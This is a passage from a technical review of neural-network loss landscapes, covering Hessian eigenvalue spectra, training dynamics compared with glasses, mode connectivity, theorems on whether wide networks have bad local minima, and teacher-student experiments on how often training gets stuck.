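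Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, found the same pattern in larger networks, including an image classifier with 28 million parameters and 50,000 training examples, and confirmed that the isolated eigenvalues come from the first sum. According to *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022), the eigenvalues of trained networks approximately follow a power law. Training seems to create much of this structure, since *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) notes that the isolated eigenvalues are fewer, smaller or absent at the start of training. Random matrices can still be useful if the structure is added by hand. *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* (2022) models the Hessian as a matrix with a few large eigenvalues plus random noise from sampling the data.

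Curvature in real networks also depends on location, whereas Bray and Dean's landscape has the same statistics everywhere. Fort and Scherlis (2018), in *The Goldilocks zone*, examined random weight settings at different distances from the origin. They found a thick shell in which the surface curved upward along the vast majority of random directions, even though only a slim majority of the eigenvalues there were positive. Both can be true because the curvature along a random direction is a weighted average of all the eigenvalues, so a few large positive ones can outweigh many small negative ones. The usual methods for choosing starting weights put the network inside this shell.

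### Language models

The Hessian of a model with 120 billion parameters has more than 10²² entries, too many to write down. The Lanczos method estimates its eigenvalues by multiplying the Hessian by a sequence of vectors, and each product takes about as much computation as two gradient calculations. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, applied the method to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on outputs from a DeepSeek model. The distribution of eigenvalues again had a huge peak near zero. Granziol estimated that about one ten-billionth of the directions, or around seven out of 70 billion, account for most of the curvature. This estimate is rough because it uses only ten Lanczos steps.

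Granziol also compared real text with random data. On random data, a trained language model had no isolated eigenvalues, and in one case the spectrum looked roughly like a squashed semicircle. On news articles, isolated eigenvalues appeared, and their number grew with the amount of text. The spectrum therefore departs from the random-matrix picture at least partly because of structure in the data.

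Unexpectedly, the 70-billion-parameter model had very large negative eigenvalues, down to about −82,000, so its loss would fall steeply in some directions. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, saw the same in OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. This doesn't show that large models stop training at saddles, because the researchers measured the loss on public collections of text, which may differ from the models' own training data. For Pythia, a family of models with published training data, Granziol could measure the loss on both the training data and other text. In the 12-billion-parameter version, the negative eigenvalues disappeared as the sample of training data grew, but they remained on another data set.

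A Hessian can also look random because it was measured poorly. Granziol and Juarev estimated each Hessian-vector product by moving the parameters a small step in both directions and comparing the gradients. In a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, isolated eigenvalues stood out for steps between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but with a step of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻², the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

Real landscapes do resemble random ones in how tightly the parameters are coupled, at least between layers. Granziol and Juarev multiplied the Hessian of a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters by a random vector, once in full and once ignoring all curvature between different layers. If the layers were independent, the two results would have a cosine similarity of 1. The average was 0.31. A Hessian with 28 equal blocks and entries of the same typical size everywhere would give about 0.19. The loss of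 this model is therefore far from a sum of separate terms, one for each layer. Other ways of dividing up the parameters may give a different answer. In *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved that the Hessian becomes nearly block-diagonal as the number of classes grows. Their proof covers linear models and networks with one hidden layer, at their random starting weights.

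### Training compared with a cooling glass

The spin-glass model also predicts how training should unfold. A liquid that cools suddenly into a glass gets stuck in local minima of its energy and then ages, meaning that it rearranges more slowly the longer it has been cold. In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018) looked for ageing in neural networks. They trained a network for a waiting time, recorded its weights, and measured how far they moved afterwards. In the spherical spin glass with p = 3, the energy levels off among the highest minima and the ageing continues.

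They trained four networks on standard image collections. The smallest was a convolutional network with about 60,000 weights, and one of the largest was an 18-layer residual network with about 20 million. At first the loss hardly changed. Then it fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, and the networks aged much as a glass does. The ageing stopped once the loss had fallen nearly to zero, but the weights kept drifting along the bottom of the landscape at a rate set by the noise in the gradient. Only the residual network did not fully reach this phase in the time available.

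Barriers do not seem to have caused the slowdown. One of the four networks had a single hidden layer of 10,000 units, wide enough that theory predicts no barriers, and it slowed down like the others. Baity-Jesi and colleagues concluded that training slows because more and more directions become flat.

They then cut that hidden layer from 10,000 units to 10 and trained the network on CIFAR-10. This time the loss levelled off above zero, and the movement of the weights followed the pattern of a glass trapped in poor minima. They conjectured that large networks are in an easy phase and small ones are in a glassy phase. The final loss is weak evidence for this, because a network with ten hidden units may be unable to fit 50,000 images with any weights. The movement of the weights is better evidence, but it comes from a single network. If the conjecture is right, the spin-glass comparison works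 best for networks that are too small for their task, even though its theorems hold for a large number of dimensions.

### Curved paths between solutions

In 2018, two groups looked at whether high barriers separate trained networks, as they separate the minima of a spin glass. Draxler and colleagues, in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, and Timur Garipov and colleagues both found that a curved path of low loss could join two solutions from different random starts, which is known as mode connectivity. The straight line between the two solutions often crosses a region of high loss.

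A small example shows how both can be true. The loss (ab − 1)² from the two-weight chain is zero at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1). Every path between these points must pass through a place where ab = 0 and the loss is 1, so they lie in separate valleys. Now add a second hidden unit with weights c and d, which makes the loss (ab + cd − 1)². Start with c = d = 0 and move along the arc

a = b = cos θ, c = d = sin θ

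from θ = 0 to θ = π. Since cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, the loss is zero all the way, and the path ends at a = b = −1 with c and d back at zero. The straight line still runs through the origin, where the loss is 1. A single extra unit has joined the two valleys, and only a curved path reveals it.

The loss can stay low along a straight line between two solutions if they are related. Sagun and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with large batches, then continued with small batches. They found no barrier on the straight line between the two end points, although the second was about one percentage point more accurate. They took this as a sign that basins thought to be separate may be one, but their two solutions were related, since the second run began where the first ended. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) points out that straight paths of low loss usually require either that the two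 networks share the early part of their training or that the hidden units of one be reordered to match the other.

In 2018 the evidence for curved paths came from image classifiers, and it has grown since. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier methods were unreliable for networks with different random starts, and developed one that works on more architectures, including transformers. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) applies this method to networks that had learned to add numbers modulo 97. Along the path between two of them, the loss stayed below 0.0015 and the accuracy above 99.85%, and ten repetitions gave similar results. The paper conjectures that all the low-loss settings of this network form a single connected region.

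These paths are hard to reconcile with a landscape of isolated minima separated by high barriers. But each path connects two solutions that training has already found, and researchers look for low loss between them. Connecting more pairs of good solutions would not reveal a bad local minimum elsewhere in the landscape.

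## Is it proved that large networks have no bad local minima?

A proof could show that a landscape has no bad local minima, but a search can't, because it can't check every point. Mathematicians have proved that some kinds of network have none, and that in some others the regions containing them take up very little space. They have also proved that ordinary networks can have bad local minima at any width and depth. Most of the positive results depend on the rank of the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives.

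### When a zero gradient forces a perfect fit

Take a network with one output, p parameters and n training examples. Write R for the list of its n prediction errors (output minus label), so that the squared loss is half the sum of their squares. The Jacobian J has one row for each example and one column for each parameter, and each entry is the derivative of that example's output with respect to that parameter. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is

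∇L = JᵀR

The slope for each parameter is therefore a weighted sum of the errors. At a critical point all p sums are zero, and any one sum can be zero because nonzero errors cancel. But if J has rank n, meaning its n rows are linearly independent, all p sums can be zero only if every error is zero. So every critical point where J has rank n is a perfect fit. Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023) build their results on this observation in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*.

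For example, suppose we fit a line with output wx, where w is the only parameter, to two examples: x = 1 with label 1 and x = 2 with label 0. The gradient is R₁ + 2R₂, where R₁ and R₂ are the errors on the two examples. It is zero at w = 0.2, where R₁ = −0.8 and R₂ = 0.4, so the two terms cancel. Now add a second parameter b, so that the output is wx + b. The gradient gains a second component, R₁ + R₂, and both components can be zero only if both errors are zero. The only critical point is now the perfect fit, w = −1 and b = 2.

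A matrix with p columns has rank at most p, so the argument requires at least as many parameters as examples. A network with ten outputs has ten errors per example, so it needs at least ten times as many parameters. For the 50,000 training examples in CIFAR-10, that is 500,000 parameters. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 all had more than 1.2 million.

Having enough parameters does not guarantee that the Jacobian has full rank everywhere. For the two-weight chain with loss (ab − 1)², the Jacobian is (b, a), which has rank 1 except at the origin. A critical point with positive loss can therefore occur only at the origin, and the origin is a saddle.

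This argument does not depend on chance. In the dimensional argument, nearly all critical points at high loss are saddles, whereas if J has full rank everywhere at high loss, there are no critical points there, not even saddles. The number of parameters also matters only relative to the number of examples. A million parameters cannot give J full rank for two million examples, though two were enough for two examples.

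The argument also applies to other common losses if R is replaced by the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, these derivatives are never all zero, so there are no critical points where J has full rank. The argument fails with weight decay, which adds a multiple of the parameters to the gradient. This term can cancel the contribution from the errors, so the gradient can be zero even when the errors are not.

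### Networks with no bad local minima

A network can lose rank at many points without any of them being a bad local minimum. In 2016, Kenji Kawaguchi proved that in linear networks of any depth and width, every critical point that isn't a global minimum is a saddle, which extended Baldi and Hornik's result for one hidden layer. Depth can make these saddles very flat, though. For a chain of three weights with loss (abc − 1)², all the second derivatives are zero at the origin. Moving all three weights from 0 to 0.01 lowers the loss by only about two millionths, compared with about two ten-thousandths for a chain of two weights.

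*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for tree tensor networks, which can compute nonlinear functions. These networks have branches, unlike a deep linear network, which is a single chain of matrices. Each node combines the outputs of its branches in a way that is linear in each output separately, as the product xy is linear in x and in y. If such a network can represent the target function exactly, then every local minimum is global, provided that no smaller weights produce the same function. AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI wrote a version of the proof that the proof checker Lean verified.

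These networks can represent parity, the function that outputs whether the number of 1s among the input bits is odd. Gradient descent cannot, in general, learn parity functions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of bits. For 16 bits, Furman and colleagues found a half-learned setting near which the loss falls by at most a constant times the ninth power of the distance from that setting. A landscape can therefore be extremely hard to descend even if it has no bad local minima of this kind.

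For ordinary nonlinear networks, the simplest way to get full rank is to make one layer very wide. The columns of J that belong to the output weights are the last hidden layer's outputs on the n examples. If that layer has n units with linearly independent outputs, these columns alone give J rank n. In 2017, Quynh Nguyen and Matthias Hein extended this idea to deep networks with smooth activation functions (the functions that units apply to their inputs). They required one layer to have about as many units as there are examples, and no later layer to be wider than the one before it. A critical point is then a global minimum if the wide layer's outputs are linearly independent there and the later weight matrices have full rank.

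For CIFAR-10, the layer would need about 50,000 units, and connecting them directly to the 3,072 inputs would take 154 million weights. Soudry and Hoffer (2017) pointed out in *Exponentially vanishing sub-optimal local minima in multilayer neural networks* that training only the last layer of such a network is enough to reach zero training error, which makes little use of the network's nonlinearity.

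### Following the whole training run

Even if the rank is full at one setting, training can move to another where it drops. Neural tangent kernel theory addresses this by tracking the kernel, K = JJᵀ, during training. The squared length of the gradient is RᵀKR, which is at least the smallest eigenvalue of K times the sum of squared errors. If that eigenvalue stays above some fixed positive number, the gradient cannot vanish before the errors do, and the loss shrinks exponentially. In a very wide network with suitably scaled outputs, each unit's weights need to change only slightly to fit the data, so K hardly changes.

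Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, gave a proof, fully checked in Lean, for networks with one hidden layer and calculated the widths it requires. With tanh units, the proof requires between 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 5.4 × 10¹⁵ hidden units for 16 examples with 8 inputs each, and at least 10¹⁶ for 32 examples with 16 inputs each. Nearly all of this width is needed to keep K close to its starting value. Making K well-behaved at the start takes about 200 million units in the smaller case.

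Full rank for 16 examples takes as few as 16 parameters. The gap between 16 parameters and 10¹⁵ units shows how much harder it is to prove something about a training run than about a point in the landscape. Zhu's widths are sufficient for the proof, but much smaller networks easily fit 16 examples.

In mean-field theory, the units can move further. The output is divided by the number of units instead of the square root of that number, and the network is treated as a distribution of units that shifts during training. In 2018, Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach proved that, under certain conditions, if an infinitely wide network starts with sufficiently varied units and its training converges, it converges to a global minimum. The theorem doesn't give a finite width at which this is guaranteed.

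### Bad local minima at every width

*Barron Smoothness for Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) states that every local minimum is global once a network is heavily overparameterised, with more weights than training examples. This is false without further conditions. Even if J has full rank at almost every setting of the weights, it can lack full rank at a local minimum, because a local minimum can be a single point.

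The simplest counterexample has one ReLU unit, one weight w and the loss

(1 − ReLU(w))²

The loss is zero at w = 1. For every negative w, the unit outputs zero and the loss is 1. Researchers call such a unit dead. No nearby value of w gives a lower loss, and because the slope is zero, gradient descent never changes w.

Dead units rely on the flat part of the ReLU function, but networks with smooth activations can also have bad local minima. A theorem from the 1990s claimed that sigmoid networks have none if they have one hidden layer and at least as many hidden units as examples. Ding, Li and Sun (2019) showed that this theorem is wrong in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*. They had first hoped to extend it, and proved that wide networks with suitable activations have no bad local minima when there are only one or two examples. Their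 proof failed for three examples and three units, which led them to a counterexample that they then generalised to any number of units and layers.

Their main constructions cover different activations and data sets. In the table, d₀ is the number of inputs.

| Activation | Network | Inputs | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth and curved somewhere, such as sigmoid or tanh | Any depth and width, with at least two units in the last hidden layer | Almost any, if n > d₀²/2 + 3d₀/2 | Chosen to suit the inputs |
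| Linear on some interval, such as ReLU or leaky ReLU | Any depth, with every hidden layer wider than the input | Almost any, if n > d₀ + 1 | Almost any that the network can fit |
| Sigmoid | One hidden layer with at least n units | Almost any single numbers, if n > 5 | A set of positive volume |

Bad local minima are simple to explain when the activations have a linear stretch. If every unit stays on its linear stretch for every example, the network computes a linear function plus a constant. Suppose the weights make this function the best linear fit to the data. Small changes to the weights leave every unit on its linear stretch, so the network still computes a linear function and cannot fit the data better. A larger change could bend the function and fit the data perfectly, but gradient descent doesn't make one because the gradient is zero.

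The result for smooth activations covers a wide range of depths and widths but a narrower range of datasets. For full-size CIFAR-10 images, it would need more than 4.7 million examples, and the labels must take special values that random noise would almost certainly spoil. The ReLU result does apply to images of that size if every hidden layer has more than 3,072 units. Ding and colleagues concluded that the absence of bad local minima may not be the reason large networks are easy to train.

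Several theorems establish that wide networks often have a weaker property: from any setting of the weights, there is a path to lower loss that never goes uphill. The dead unit also has this property, since the loss is flat from w = −1 to w = 0 and then falls as w increases to 1. But gradient descent started at w = −1 doesn't move, because it follows the slope and the slope there is zero.

*Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (2025) gives an example of bad local minima that training reaches from a set of starting points with positive volume. The units raise their input to an even power, and the target function is positive everywhere. If all the input weights are zero and all the output weights are negative, the network's output is zero. Small changes to the weights can only keep the output at zero or make it negative, and a negative output is further from the target.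 These weights are therefore a bad local minimum at every width.

Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, constructed a ReLU teacher with three hidden units for which students of every width from three upward have a bad local minimum. A wider student inherits the three-unit student's minimum when a unit is split into several copies that point in the same direction. Extra units can still make global minima easier to reach, as Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) found in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*. Zimmermann and colleagues also proved that adding a trainable linear connection directly from input to output removes every bad minimum whose output weights are all non-negative, provided that the teacher's output weights are positive and its units' input weights lie in one plane. They used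 AI heavily to find their proofs, which were checked in Lean.

Both of these results are about the average loss over infinitely many examples. Wang, Díaz and Jiang (2026), in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization*, showed that for losses with kinks, a landscape can have no bad local minima with infinite data and still have them with any finite amount. Their problem was to recover a hidden vector from squared measurements of it. In four or more dimensions, the chance of a bad local minimum stays above 13.6% in the limit of many measurements. They illustrate the cause with the function

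−t² + c|t|

where c is an average of n random numbers with mean zero. With infinite data c is zero, and the point t = 0 is a maximum. With finite data c is positive half the time, and however small it is, the kink then outweighs the curve close to t = 0 and creates a local minimum. Their problem is not a neural network, so it does not show that ReLU networks behave in this way. It does show that the step from infinite to finite data needs its own proof. Zimmermann and colleagues have one only for minima that remain lowest within a ball of fixed radius.

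### How little room they can take up

Adding units to the dead-unit example shows how bad minima can exist at every width and still become rare by volume. Let the output be the sum of vᵢ ReLU(wᵢ) over m units, with a single example whose label is 1. If at least one wᵢ is positive, the Jacobian is not zero, so the gradient is zero only if the fit is perfect. The whole network is dead only when every wᵢ is negative. If each starting weight is independently equally likely to be positive or negative, this happens with probability 2^−m, which is 1 in 2 for one unit, 1 in 1,024 for ten, and about 1 in 10³⁰ for a hundred. Proving that a bad minimum exists therefore doesn't show how much of the space bad minima occupy.

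For larger data sets, the natural parts of parameter space to measure are activation regions. Within each region, every unit stays either on or off for a given training example, and this on-off pattern largely determines the rank of J.

Soudry and Hoffer used these regions to bound the volume of bad minima in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU or leaky ReLU units, trained with squared loss to separate two classes. They counted a minimum as bad if the network there misclassifies more than a fraction ε of the training examples. A minimum itself usually has no volume, so they measured the regions that contain a bad one. They defined a region's volume as the probability that first-layer weights drawn from a normal distribution fall in it.

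The proof has two steps. At a differentiable local minimum, the errors must cancel as in the gradient formula, so a large number of errors is possible only if the on-off pattern has low rank. Random weights and normally distributed inputs rarely produce such a pattern. With d₁ hidden units, the expected share of the space in regions with bad minima is at most about

exp(−γ n^(3/4) (d₀d₁)^(1/4))

For ReLU units, γ is 0.23 ε^(3/4). Soudry and Hoffer also proved that regions with a global minimum make up at least about exp(−2n log n) of the space, and that the ratio of bad to good regions falls exponentially to zero as n grows.

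The comparison offers limited reassurance because the guaranteed share for the good regions is itself minute, about 10^−470,000 for n = 50,000. The true share may be far larger, but the theorem does not rule out that most regions contain no minimum of any kind, in which case training would have to cross many of them before settling.

The theorem also assumes that the inputs are independent normal numbers and that n goes to infinity. It needs more than about n log⁴n / d₀ hidden units, but fewer than n. At the size of CIFAR-10, log⁴n is about 13,700. The lower limit would then be about 220,000 units and the upper limit 50,000, so no network could satisfy both conditions taken literally.

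In experiments, much smaller networks reached zero or near-zero training error. Soudry and Hoffer divided the classes of standard image collections into two groups and trained networks with about as many parameters as examples. Training error was 0% on MNIST with 89 hidden units, 0% on CIFAR-10 with 16 units, and 0.1% on ImageNet, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with 105 units. These results support the claim that training can succeed at this size, but they don't measure how much of the landscape is bad.

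### Counting regions and measuring them

Karhadkar and colleagues dropped the assumption of normally distributed inputs and counted regions instead. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. With d₁ units and n examples there are 2^(nd₁) possible on-off patterns. They proved that for almost every data set, all but a fraction ε of these patterns have no bad differentiable local minima with non-zero output weights, provided that

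d₀d₁ ≥ n and d₁ ≥ C log(n/(εd₀))

for some constant C. The product d₀d₁ is the number of first-layer weights, so the first condition is the familiar one that parameters must outnumber examples. The second comes from a theorem about random matrices of zeros and ones, which are very unlikely to lose rank when they are large. A similar theorem holds for deep networks whose last hidden layer has slightly more than n units.

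However, most of the counted patterns may be impossible. With 100 examples and 10 inputs, a unit without a bias has about 10³⁰ conceivable patterns, but a straight cut through the data can produce only about 4 × 10¹² of them. For a layer of ten units, only about one in 10¹⁷⁵ patterns can occur. A small exceptional fraction ε of all patterns could therefore include every pattern that can occur.

Karhadkar and colleagues close this gap in two cases. If there are at least as many inputs as examples, every pattern can occur, and the theorem applies to real regions. But a linear model can already fit almost any such data set, so this is the case where bad minima were least to be feared. The other case is data with a single input. Each unit then switches on or off at one threshold, which leaves only 2n patterns per unit, and J has full rank once the layer has collected enough different thresholds.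 This takes

d₁ ≥ 2n log(n/ε)

units. For 100 examples and ε = 0.01, that is about 1,840. Here the result also covers minima on the boundaries between regions, where the loss has kinks. With a little more than twice as many units, about 1,980 with positive output weights and as many with negative ones, all but a fraction ε of the regions contain a global minimum as well, which Soudry and Hoffer's theorem did not show.

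A count of regions is still not a volume, because regions can differ enormously in size. To get from one to the other, Karhadkar and colleagues had to assume that the examples are not too close together. For inputs between −1 and 1 that are at least φ apart, J has full rank on all but a fraction ε of a box of weights and biases if

d₁ ≥ (4/φ) log(n/ε)

With 100 evenly spaced inputs, this again gives about 1,800 units. If two of the inputs are only 0.0001 apart, it gives about 370,000. More units are needed because J has full rank only if the network can distinguish the examples, and few random thresholds fall in so narrow a gap.

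For data with more inputs the corresponding assumption is called anticoncentration. Draw a random unit and note for which examples it is on. No fixed weighted sum of these on-off values may equal zero with probability greater than 1 − γ, where γ is a positive number that describes the data set. J then has full rank with probability at least 1 − ε, for weights drawn from a normal distribution, if

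d₁ ≥ (8/γ²) log(d₀/ε) + (2/γ)(n/d₀ + 1)

Perpendicular inputs have γ = ½. If two inputs are one degree apart, γ is at most 1/180, because a random unit almost always responds to both in the same way. For 3,072 inputs and ε = 0.01, the formula then requires more than three million units.

Random data require a much smaller width. Karhadkar and colleagues computed the rank of J at random starting weights, with 100 trials for each combination of sizes. For a fixed number of inputs, the width needed for full rank grew in proportion to the number of examples. When the number of inputs grew along with the number of examples, the required width stayed constant. Both findings agree with the condition d₀d₁ ≥ n.

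Training does not stay in the region where it starts, so a volume close to zero does not tell us how often training ends in a bad minimum. Soudry and Hoffer warned that bad minima in tiny regions may still have exponentially large basins of attraction. Their theorem also excludes minima on the boundaries between regions, although in their experiments on random data, training ended well away from any boundary.

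These volume results also concern the loss without weight decay. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) finds that, with weight decay, the width of a two-layer ReLU network must reach about the smaller of 2ⁿ and n^d₀, where n is the number of examples and d₀ the number of inputs, before almost all regions contain a global minimum and no bad local minima. For 100 examples with 10 inputs, that is about 10²⁰ units. Even at that width, training that starts from small weights can converge to a bad local minimum.

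## How often does training end in a bad local minimum, and does adding units help?

We can measure how often training ends in a bad minimum by training a network thousands of times and counting the runs that do. Identifying those runs requires knowing the lowest attainable loss, which nobody knows for most networks. In the teacher-student setting, the lowest loss is zero if the student has at least as many hidden units as the teacher, because the student can then reproduce the teacher's outputs exactly.

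### Training a student to copy a teacher

In the version that researchers have studied most, the teacher has k hidden ReLU units and the student has n:

teacher(x) = Σ ReLU(vⱼ·x), student(x) = Σ ReLU(wᵢ·x)

Training adjusts the student's weight vectors wᵢ. The teacher's vectors vⱼ are fixed, perpendicular to each other and of length 1. The units have no biases, and every output weight is 1. The inputs are normally distributed, and the loss is half the squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs, averaged over all possible inputs. This is equivalent to having unlimited training data, so a student with a low loss will also match the teacher closely on new inputs. The average has an exact formula in terms of the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them, so gradient descent can be run without sampling inputs.

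Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, trained 1,000 student networks from random starting weights for each combination of sizes up to 20. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a bad local minimum.

| Teacher units | Equally wide student | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
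| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | none |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% | none |
| 18 | 90.0% | 36.9% | none |

These are proven local minima. Safran and Shamir stopped each run when the gradient had almost vanished, then used exact arithmetic to check the surroundings. If ε is the length of the gradient there, λ the smallest Hessian eigenvalue and B a bound on the third derivatives, then moving a distance t in any direction changes the loss by at least

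−εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6

When ε is tiny and λ is positive, this expression is above zero at some small distance. The loss at the stopping point is then lower than at every point on a sphere of that radius around it, so a local minimum must lie inside the sphere. For six units, the sphere had a radius of about 10⁻⁷ and the loss was at least 0.025.

The number of parameters does not predict these results. In the experiments, the network had as many inputs as the teacher had units. A student with 20 units learning from a teacher with 20 has 400 parameters and got stuck in 94% of runs, while a student with 19 units learning from a teacher with 17 has only 323 and never got stuck. Safran and Shamir also proved that the bad minima persist however many inputs are added, so a six-unit student with a million inputs has six million parameters and the same bad minimum.

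Even a student stuck in a bad minimum reproduces about 99% of the variation in the teacher's output. With 17 teacher units, a student that always gave the teacher's average output would have a loss of about 2.9, while the average loss at the bad minima was 0.027.

### A unit that points backwards

At the bad minimum for six units, five student units each nearly match a different teacher unit. The sixth points away from the remaining teacher unit, with a weight of −0.60 in the direction where that teacher unit has a weight of 1. The other five student units each have a weight of about 0.31 in that direction.

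A simple identity shows why this arrangement works so well:

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2

Reversing a unit changes the sign of z but not |z|. A reversed unit therefore gets the |z| term of the function right, and its error is linear in the input. The other units can correct this error because the linear part of the student's output is half the sum of its weight vectors. Along the neglected direction, the five other units contribute 0.308 each and the reversed unit contributes −0.60, for a total of about 0.94, close to the teacher's 1. Huang and colleagues call this "compensation" and argue that it stops the reversed unit from turning around. A larger network has more units to share the compensation, which may be why larger students got stuck more often.

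Other activation functions fit this explanation. If the units square their input, a reversed unit gives exactly the right output, so there is nothing to compensate for. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2023), in *On the Impact of Overparameterization on the Training*, proved that with such units, normally distributed inputs and unlimited data, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) recovers the teacher from almost every starting point, provided the student has at least as many units as the teacher. S-shaped functions that are symmetric about the origin are the opposite case, because a reversed unit's output always has the wrong sign. Huang and colleagues found no reversed units in a few runs with such a function, but did find them with leaky ReLU.

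### Splitting a unit

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, studied how adding one unit affects a bad minimum. They split a unit with weights w into two units with weights αw and (1 − α)w, where α is between 0 and 1. The split leaves the network's output unchanged and produces a critical point of the wider network, much as in Fukumizu and Amari's construction. Whether that point is still a minimum depends on the curvature.

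Suppose that before the split, the unit's weights move in a direction u of length 1. The curvature of the loss in that direction is

½ + e(u)

The ½ is there because the unit is on for half of all inputs, and moving its weights changes the output for those inputs. The term e(u) comes from the errors that remain, and it can be negative. At a minimum, the ½ has to outweigh it. After the split, one copy can move by u while the other moves by −u. Their effects on the output cancel to first order, so the ½ drops out and the curvature becomes

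(1/α + 1/(1 − α)) e(u)

For two equal halves this is 4e(u). If e(u) is negative for some direction u, the split point is a saddle, and the student can escape by moving the two copies apart. A perfect fit has no errors, so e(u) is zero and a global minimum stays global however its units are split.

Safran and colleagues proved that at least one unit has such a direction if the student is no wider than the teacher before the split and the lengths of its weight vectors add up to at most k. They couldn't prove that every bad minimum meets the second condition, so they checked by experiment. For every width from 6 to 100, they trained 500 students from ordinary starting weights and 100 from very large ones. All the bad minima they found met the condition, and splitting any unit would have turned each of these minima into a saddle.

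The result does not hold for every teacher. Zimmermann and colleagues constructed a three-unit teacher with a bad minimum that splitting preserves. The result also covers only minima inherited from the narrower network, and Safran and colleagues warned that a wider network might have new ones.

Extra units help training reach a global minimum more often, but they make the landscape near those minima less well behaved. When student and teacher are equally wide, the loss surface curves upward in every direction around each global minimum, with a curvature of at least 0.09. With even one extra unit, the global minima form connected sets, and there are points arbitrarily close to them where the surface curves downward in some direction. Some standard convergence guarantees then fail.

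### Families of bad minima

Huang and colleagues worked out which bad minima a wider student has. They used the fact that the loss depends only on overlaps, which are the dot products between pairs of student weight vectors and between student and teacher vectors. Because the inputs are normally distributed, the signals arriving at the units are jointly normal, and the overlaps determine their distribution. With 17 units each in the student and teacher, there are 442 overlaps (153 among student vectors and 289 between student and teacher vectors), whether the network has 17 inputs or a million. Gradient flow becomes a set of equations for how the overlaps change over time, and a local minimum is a point where they settle.

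They solved the equations from 10,000 random starts and found that the final losses clustered at a few separate levels, each corresponding to a particular number of reversed student units. To confirm this, they assumed that the reversed units all behave like one another and that the remaining units do too. For equal widths this reduces the problem to 11 equations, and the solutions matched the observed loss levels. The table shows where the runs ended for a teacher with 17 units. The last row is the remainder after adding up the paper's figures.

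| Reversed units | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |
| Not listed | 3.85% | 18.79% | 0.01% |

The figures in the column for 17 student units are close to what we would expect if each unit had an 11.3% chance of ending up reversed, independently of the others. In that case, 13.1% of runs would have no reversed units, and the shares for one to four would be 28.3%, 28.7%, 18.3% and 8.1%, all within one percentage point of the actual figures. More units make complete success less likely, much as more dimensions did in the two-valley landscape described earlier. The student does even worse than that comparison suggests, because each unit's chance of reversal also grows with the size of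 the network. Huang and colleagues' success rates imply a chance of about 4% per unit for networks of 10 units and about 14% for networks of 20.

These figures also show that a type of minimum can make up a very different share of the minima than of the runs. Any of the 17 teacher units can be the neglected one, so there are 17 times as many minima with one reversed unit as there are global minima. For two, three and four reversed units the factors are 136, 680 and 2,380. If each family has only one member apart from such relabelling, global minima make up about 0.03% of the minima in the table, yet 13% of runs reach one. For six units, where Safran and Shamir found a single family of bad minima, global minima are one in seven and 99.7% of runs reach one. In both cases gradient descent reaches global minima far more often than their share of the minima would suggest, but with 17 units most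 runs still don't reach one.

### One extra unit, then two

The minima with one reversed unit disappear with 18 student units, where Huang and colleagues could find no stable solution of that kind and no run ended in one. They also took bad minima of the 17-unit student, added an idle unit and slightly changed the weights. The wider student moved away from the minimum, while the 17-unit student returned to it. Both results agree with the splitting argument.

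Minima with more reversed units remain, however, and runs with four reversed units became slightly more common. These minima are not just old ones with an idle unit added. Safran and Shamir had already found a small example in a nine-unit student of an eight-unit teacher. Two student units point away from the same teacher unit, and the other seven each have a weight of 0.23 in its direction. The weights in that direction again add up to about 0.94.

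The listed families account for only 81% of the runs with 18 student units. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but its appendices suggest two reasons. The table of families omits minima with five and six reversed units, which the appendices show, and 5.62% of runs at this size are classified in a separate count as not having settled in any minimum. That would leave roughly 13% of runs for the omitted families. With 17 student units, almost every run settled, so the 3.85% of runs outside the listed families probably had five or more reversed units, compared with the 3.5% predicted by the independent-reversal pattern.

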